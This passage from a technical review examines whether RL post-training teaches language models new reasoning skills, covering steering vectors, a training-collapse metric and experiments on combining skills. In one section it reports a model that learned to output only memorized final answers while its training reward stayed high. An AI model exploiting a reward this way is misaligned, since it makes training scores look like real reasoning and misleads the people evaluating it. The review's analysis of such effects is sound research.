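Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

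To separate format from correctness, Du and colleagues then measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the required format, and lenient accuracy, which requires only the right answer. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model at every token, which amounts to adding one fixed vector.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required wrapper |
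|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with the vector | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| RL-trained model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The vector did slightly better than RL on every measure here, although the abstract reports a recovery of about 80%. Most of what it recovered was the wrapper. The confidence intervals imply a test set of about 120 problems, so the lenient scores are too close to rank the three models.

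The first run seemed to stop improving because its learning rate had been shrinking towards zero. When the researchers restarted from that point and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in the same test, and 98.3% of answers had the right wrapper. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a larger gain in format. If this test also had 120 problems, the reasoning gain was 13 problems in a single run, so its size is quite uncertain.

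Another comparison fits the idea that format explains more of the gain on easy problems than on hard ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the RL model's 61.4%.

The researchers also checked whether RL had made any problems newly solvable. With a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the RL model got right but the base model got wrong when it always took the most probable token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. But these problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time on a single try, so the test shows little about problems near the limit of what a model can do.

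### Features that matter but don't transfer

The most interesting result for steering involves a small set of features linked to arithmetic. Du and colleagues chose these because they were active in the base model's rare correct solutions, responded more to hard problems than trivial ones, grew stronger during RL, and were prominent late in a solution.

Removing the arithmetic features from the RL-trained model lowered its lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500, but had almost no effect on general-knowledge questions. In one example, the model still wrote what looked like an orderly solution but got the numbers wrong. Removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

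Putting the features into the base model did much less. Adding their directions uniformly did not reproduce the effect of RL. Holding the features at a chosen level of activity worked better, but gained only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The features stayed active during a solution in the RL-trained model but faded in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which a constant vector can't supply.

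The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because the features came from an autoencoder and nobody optimized the added vector for correct answers. By contrast, Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors recovered most of RL's gain in several models, including a 1.5B Qwen model. The arithmetic features were also active in some of the base model's own solutions, so RL didn't create them. It may instead have changed what keeps them active, which would still be a real change in the network.

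### How long training can do damage

Long runs can also undo behavior that worked. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to write only the final answer, probably because it had memorized many of the answers. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length. A rising reward on training problems is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons better.

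A more general breakdown is training collapse, when scores fall and don't recover. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* describes a warning sign called principal-subspace intrusion, or PSI. At each check, Cai and colleagues ran the model in training and the frozen base model on the same text and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. They then measured how much of the difference lay along the 10% of directions in which the base model's hidden states vary most:

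$$\mathrm{PSI} = \frac{\lVert XU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Each row of $X$ is the difference between the two hidden states for one token. The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Shifts in random directions would give a PSI of about 10%.

PSI squares the entries, so opposite shifts don't cancel as they do in a fixed vector. If one token moves by +0.2 along the principal directions and another by −0.2, while both move by 1 along other directions, PSI is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%.

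During stable training, PSI stayed well below 10%. In runs that later collapsed, it began to rise and fluctuate before the score visibly dropped, then kept rising as the score fell. To test whether this movement contributes to the collapse, Cai and colleagues removed it from the gradient $G$ of the hidden states whenever PSI stayed too high:

$$\tilde G = G - (GU)U^\top$$

With this correction, training remained stable for 2,000 steps and scores kept improving, while training without it eventually collapsed at every learning rate tested. Correcting only after a warning worked as well as correcting throughout, but waiting longer after the warning gave worse scores. Removing random directions, or directions of medium or low variance, helped little.

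This is fairly good evidence that movement along the principal directions contributes to collapse in these runs. Other long runs may not need the correction, since DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained for thousands of steps with other methods. A low PSI shows where the changes lie, but they could still depend on the input in complicated ways.

### Fitting vectors to successive checkpoints

Researchers could use checkpoints from one long run to test directly whether a fixed vector becomes less able to reproduce the effects of training as the run continues. For each checkpoint, they would train a fixed vector, a gated vector and a small low-rank update on the original model to imitate that checkpoint, then compare how much of the accuracy gain each recovers. If the fixed vector recovers 90% of the gain at step 200 but only 60% at step 2,000, while the gated vector stays near 90%, the later learning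 depends more on context. If all three keep recovering about the same share, longer training probably hasn't made the change harder to reproduce.

The later gains also need a separate test. If the first 200 steps add 30 points and the next 1,800 add 5, a vector that reproduces all of the early gain and none of the late gain still recovers 30/35, or 86%, of the total gain. Cai and colleagues report about that figure for fixed vectors on most tasks, so a high overall recovery could hide a complete failure to reproduce what the model learned last. Starting from the step-200 checkpoint and fitting vectors only to the later improvement would avoid this problem.

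None of the experiments above does this. Cai and colleagues fitted vectors to finished models. Du and colleagues tracked features across checkpoints but didn't train a new vector for each one. Counting the weights that change during a run can't replace the test, because it doesn't show what the changes do.

Suitable checkpoints exist. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 13 intermediate RL checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, from step 50 to step 1,375, along with the final model, to study a different question about the model's goals. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this training covered about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and another language model supplied some of the rewards, so it wasn't purely reasoning RL. The smaller OLMo-2 model that Bangera and Gupta studied also has public checkpoints, but its accuracy rose so little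 between them that a vector would have hardly any gain to recover.

In 2026, AI models solved several well-known open problems in mathematics, so the limits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model are clearly not the limits of AI. But it's unclear how much of this success came from RL and how much from pretraining or the computation spent on each problem. Outside researchers can't sample the base models thousands of times or test whether a vector would have had the same effect as RL while developers keep the base models and checkpoints private. Small controlled tasks, in which researchers know exactly what the base model has learned, are a more practical way to look for new abilities.

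## Whether training can teach new combinations of skills

Researchers can rarely tell whether an ability is new to a model pretrained on much of the internet, because the training text may have contained something similar. Experimenters can reduce this problem by inventing a task's rules, teaching the model each rule separately, and then checking whether it learns to combine them through RL.

In most of these experiments, RL improves a model's ability to combine skills if the training problems require combining them, but does little if each problem requires only one skill. Researchers disagree about whether the model also needs worked examples of combinations before RL starts.

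### Two made-up functions

Suppose the function $f$ removes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "book" becomes "bok", and $g$ adds the reversed word to the end, so that "cat" becomes "cattac". A model learns both functions under meaningless names and never sees them used together. The experimenter then asks for $f(g(\text{moon}))$. Applying $g$ gives "moonnoom", which $f$ turns into "monom".

Each likely mistake gives a different answer. Using only $f$ gives "mon", using only $g$ gives "moonnoom", and using them in the wrong order gives "monnom". The model is also very unlikely to guess "monom".

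However, a language model has usually been trained on a lot of computer code, in which one function often takes another's output as input. The experiment can therefore show that a model has learned to combine these particular functions, but combining functions in general isn't new to it.

### RL on pairs of functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 such functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model. The model first solved single-function problems with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers then removed the code and trained the model on about 116,000 of its own correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function did.

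In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways, always with the code hidden. They trained the copies on one set of functions and tested them on combinations of the others.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
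| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. This gain required both the pairs and RL. Kim and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers hardly helped.

On problems with one or two functions, the model from the first stage caught up with the RL model when it had many attempts, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' tests. But on five-function problems, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught a new skill, and that earlier studies missed this because they used problems that base models could already solve.

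But a widening lead can also mean that RL made a very rare success less rare. If the success rate on every problem rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, pass@1 rises by only 0.1 points, while pass@1024 goes from 1% to 64%. The stronger evidence is that the RL training included no problems with five functions. RL can't simply have reinforced solutions to them, so something the model learned from pairs must have carried over.

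The model's mistakes suggest that RL taught it to take the combination into account. On three-function problems, the first-stage model ignored the combination in more than half of cases, often analysing just one function. After RL on pairs, it never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function incorrectly. The first stage may have taught the model to stop after one function, since it trained only on single-function solutions. If so, part of RL's effect was to remove a habit that the experiment had created. But in that case, imitating correct answers on pairs should have helped more than it did.

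RL on string functions also helped with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basics of both tasks, then ran RL only on the string functions. Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles was 17% before RL, about 20% after RL on single functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. A model with no Countdown training in the first stage failed completely. RL seems to have taught a fairly general way of working through a problem in parts, which helped only when the model already knew the parts.

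*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar improvement with ordinary maths problems, joined in pairs so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original problems. Because the model trained on the original problems could already link some problems, this is better evidence of improvement than of a new ability.

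### Combining memory with the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue that RL creates new combinations of skills only if the model has mastered the component skills. They invented thousands of people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, others required facts in the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to remember who the editor's business partner was and what that partner's occupation was.

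The next table shows accuracy on combined questions. A path is the sequence of relations in a question, such as editor, business partner, occupation. The last column covers paths with at least one relation that never appeared in the training questions.

| Training | Familiar paths | New paths | Paths with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Supervised, then RL, both on separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
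| Supervised on separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

RL on 12,800 combined questions roughly doubled accuracy in every column, while RL on the separate skills barely helped. When the model had learned only one of the two skills beforehand, it generalized much less after the same RL on combined questions.

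Cheng and colleagues then sampled up to 512 answers per question. For the model that had first learned the separate skills, RL kept a clear lead even at 512 answers. For a model that had first trained on combined questions, the lead disappeared by about 32 answers. They conclude that RL created a new ability in the first model and only amplified an existing one in the second.

That claim goes further than the results support. Before RL, the first model answered about a quarter to a third of the combined questions correctly. The separate-skill questions also required chains of two to five facts, so the model had practised following a chain and only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt.

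Learning the components first seems to help most when the problem contains something unfamiliar. Over three training runs, it gave higher accuracy after RL on paths with a new relation (48.8% against 31.5%) but about the same on other new paths (66.3% against 67.5%). With Llama-3.2-1B, it gave lower accuracy on those other paths (58.8% against 71.5%).

### Missing patterns in Countdown

A model may be able to complete a longer chain of steps just by repeating a step it already knows. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate this from learning a new arrangement of steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and classified each solution by its pattern, such as A / B + C for 8 / 2 + 3.

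Researchers removed every training puzzle built to use A / B + C, along with its four-number extensions, such as A / B + C + D. The 1.5B model still learned to use these patterns, first the three-number one and then the longer ones. It could have learned the parts from related patterns it had trained on, such as A × B + C.

The base model could write all the missing patterns, but it very rarely wrote them for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. This resembles Venhoff and colleagues' argument about learning when to use each step, though in Countdown most of the difficulty is finding the arrangement that fits the numbers. Park and colleagues don't try to settle whether this counts as discovery or sharpening.

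The models also improved on longer puzzles. The 1.5B model's chance of solving a five-number puzzle within 32 attempts rose from 2% to 68%.

Solutions with the same number of steps differed in difficulty depending on how the steps fit together. Among four-number solutions whose last operation was division, the 1.5B model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another, but 61% when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. In the second case, the model has to write the first number and the division sign before writing the three-number expression. Results from one kind of combination may therefore not apply to another of the same length.

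### When RL doesn't start the process

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result. They invented an arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10 and scrambled the symbols for each problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions, then trained it with RL on chains of three to five problems in which each answer fed into the next.

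RL greatly improved accuracy on the longer chains when the worked solutions included two-part chains, but produced no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model had learned to solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for models that write small programs. Supervised training taught the models to combine operations, and RL preserved that ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations. In *Select and Improve*, by contrast, RL did extend chains once the model had seen short ones.

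### Training on separate skills

Researchers agree more widely that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL often brought models above 69% on individual maths skills, but these gains didn't reliably carry over to problems requiring two skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills. Their own RL on single functions also failed to carry over to combinations.

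*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training models to update lists, trees and other data structures. Some models trained on single insertions or deletions, and others on sequences of them. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. The result held for Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

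Their explanation is partly that small errors add up over a long sequence. Sequences also produce situations that are rare in single-operation training. He and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C_T$ measures how much more often a situation occurs in a sequence of $T$ steps than in the training data. For 10 steps and an error rate of 0.5%, $C_T$ is 10 if situations occur in the same proportions in the training data as in the sequence, so the model fails at most 5% of the time. If one kind of situation makes up half of the steps but only 5% of the training data, $C_T$ rises to 100 and the bound rises to 50%. The bound shows how a model can do well on single skills but poorly on combinations, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will fail.

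### What could explain the disagreement

The next table compares the main experiments. "Practice before RL" covers only what the experimenters taught, but every model had also seen some kinds of combinations in pretraining.

| Study | Practice before RL | RL problems | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | pairs | large gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | chains using memory or the prompt | chains using both | large gain |
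| Park and colleagues | none | puzzles without the missing patterns | model learned the patterns |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | single problems and two-part chains | three- to five-part chains | large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | single problems only | three- to five-part chains | no gain |
| He and colleagues | none | single operations | little or no gain |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' two runs differ in whether the model had seen short chains, so prior exposure clearly matters in that task. Yuan and colleagues' model had no such examples with the invented functions, but it was larger and may have seen nested functions in code, where they are common. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a cleaner test, in which researchers pretrained a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained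 version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Exposure to the individual rules wasn't enough for this, and pretraining also had to organise them into procedures that RL could build on.

**Difficulty.** RL needs some correct answers to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five. If a model gets a pair right 10% of the time and a longer chain right 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers to the pair has an 81% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 8 answers to the longer chain has an 8% chance. Running RL on two-part chains in the model that had never seen one would test whether the jump in difficulty caused the failure.

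These experiments mostly rewarded correct final answers, but that reward is more informative in some tasks than in others. In *Select and Improve*, the answer is always one of 11 symbols, so a model that guesses at random has a 53% chance of getting at least one of 8 answers right. RL then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before the lucky guess. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the answer is a transformed string, which is much harder to guess, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model combined the functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, unlike Yuan and colleagues, also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.

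**Run length.** The number of training steps doesn't explain much of the difference between these results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, and Yuan and colleagues for about 600. In the study by He and colleagues, only 30 steps were enough to improve the models that trained on sequences, while Yuan and colleagues' single-function training failed even over a much longer run. Park and colleagues trained for 1,635 steps. All of these runs are shorter than ProRL's, so a model that fails to start combining skills within 1,000 steps might still do so later.

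The most likely explanation is that RL can strengthen and extend combinations of skills that a model occasionally gets right, and that worked examples are one way to get the model to occasional success. Pretraining or easier RL problems may sometimes be enough to get it there.

### A new ability that a vector could still induce

If RL lets a model solve problems that require combinations of skills it almost never managed before, and those combinations weren't in the RL training, then RL has done more than make familiar answers more likely. This is evidence against pure sharpening, but it doesn't rule out that a steering vector could have had the same effect.

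In Yuan and colleagues' task, much of the improvement came from working through every function instead of stopping after one. The model needs to do this on every combined problem, so a constant trained vector might be enough to induce the habit. The frozen weights would still apply the functions, which the model had learned in the first stage. Trained vectors were also enough to teach Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal states.

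Conversely, RL can make a change that is hard to reproduce with a fixed vector even when it teaches the model no new method. In an example from another experiment in *Select and Improve*, some problems were easiest to solve by working forwards from the start, and others by working backwards from the result. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught the model both methods but had it practise each on both kinds of problem. RL then taught it which to use, mostly within about 40 steps, and raised accuracy on harder problems from 47.0% to 95.7%.

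A vector that made this model work forwards on every problem would do much worse. A model with only the forward method reached 58.3% after the same RL, scoring 99.3% on one kind of problem and 11.0% on the other. A gated vector could push the model in opposite directions on the two kinds, whereas a fixed vector would have to rely on later layers to do this. That might work here because the model can distinguish the two kinds of problem from the start.

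None of these experiments adds a steering vector to the model that RL started from. Cheng and colleagues came closest by measuring how training shifted the average hidden state for each kind of question. After supervised training on the separate skills, the shift for questions that relied on memory was in a different direction from the shift for questions that relied on the prompt, and the two remained apart after RL. When training began with combined questions, the shifts were smaller and closer together. But the researchers looked at only two dimensions of the hidden state and didn't add the shifts to a model to see whether its answers improved.

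Yuan and colleagues' setup could be used to test whether fixed vectors are enough to teach a model to combine skills. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Sinii and colleagues' fixed vectors matched full training on maths. Researchers could freeze the model already trained on the single functions and train one vector per layer with the same pairs and rewards. If the vectors also reached about 27% on three-function problems, adding the same vectors to every input would be enough to produce an ability that the model had almost never shown. If they fell well short, training gated vectors and small low-rank updates in the same way would show how much the change needs to depend on the input.
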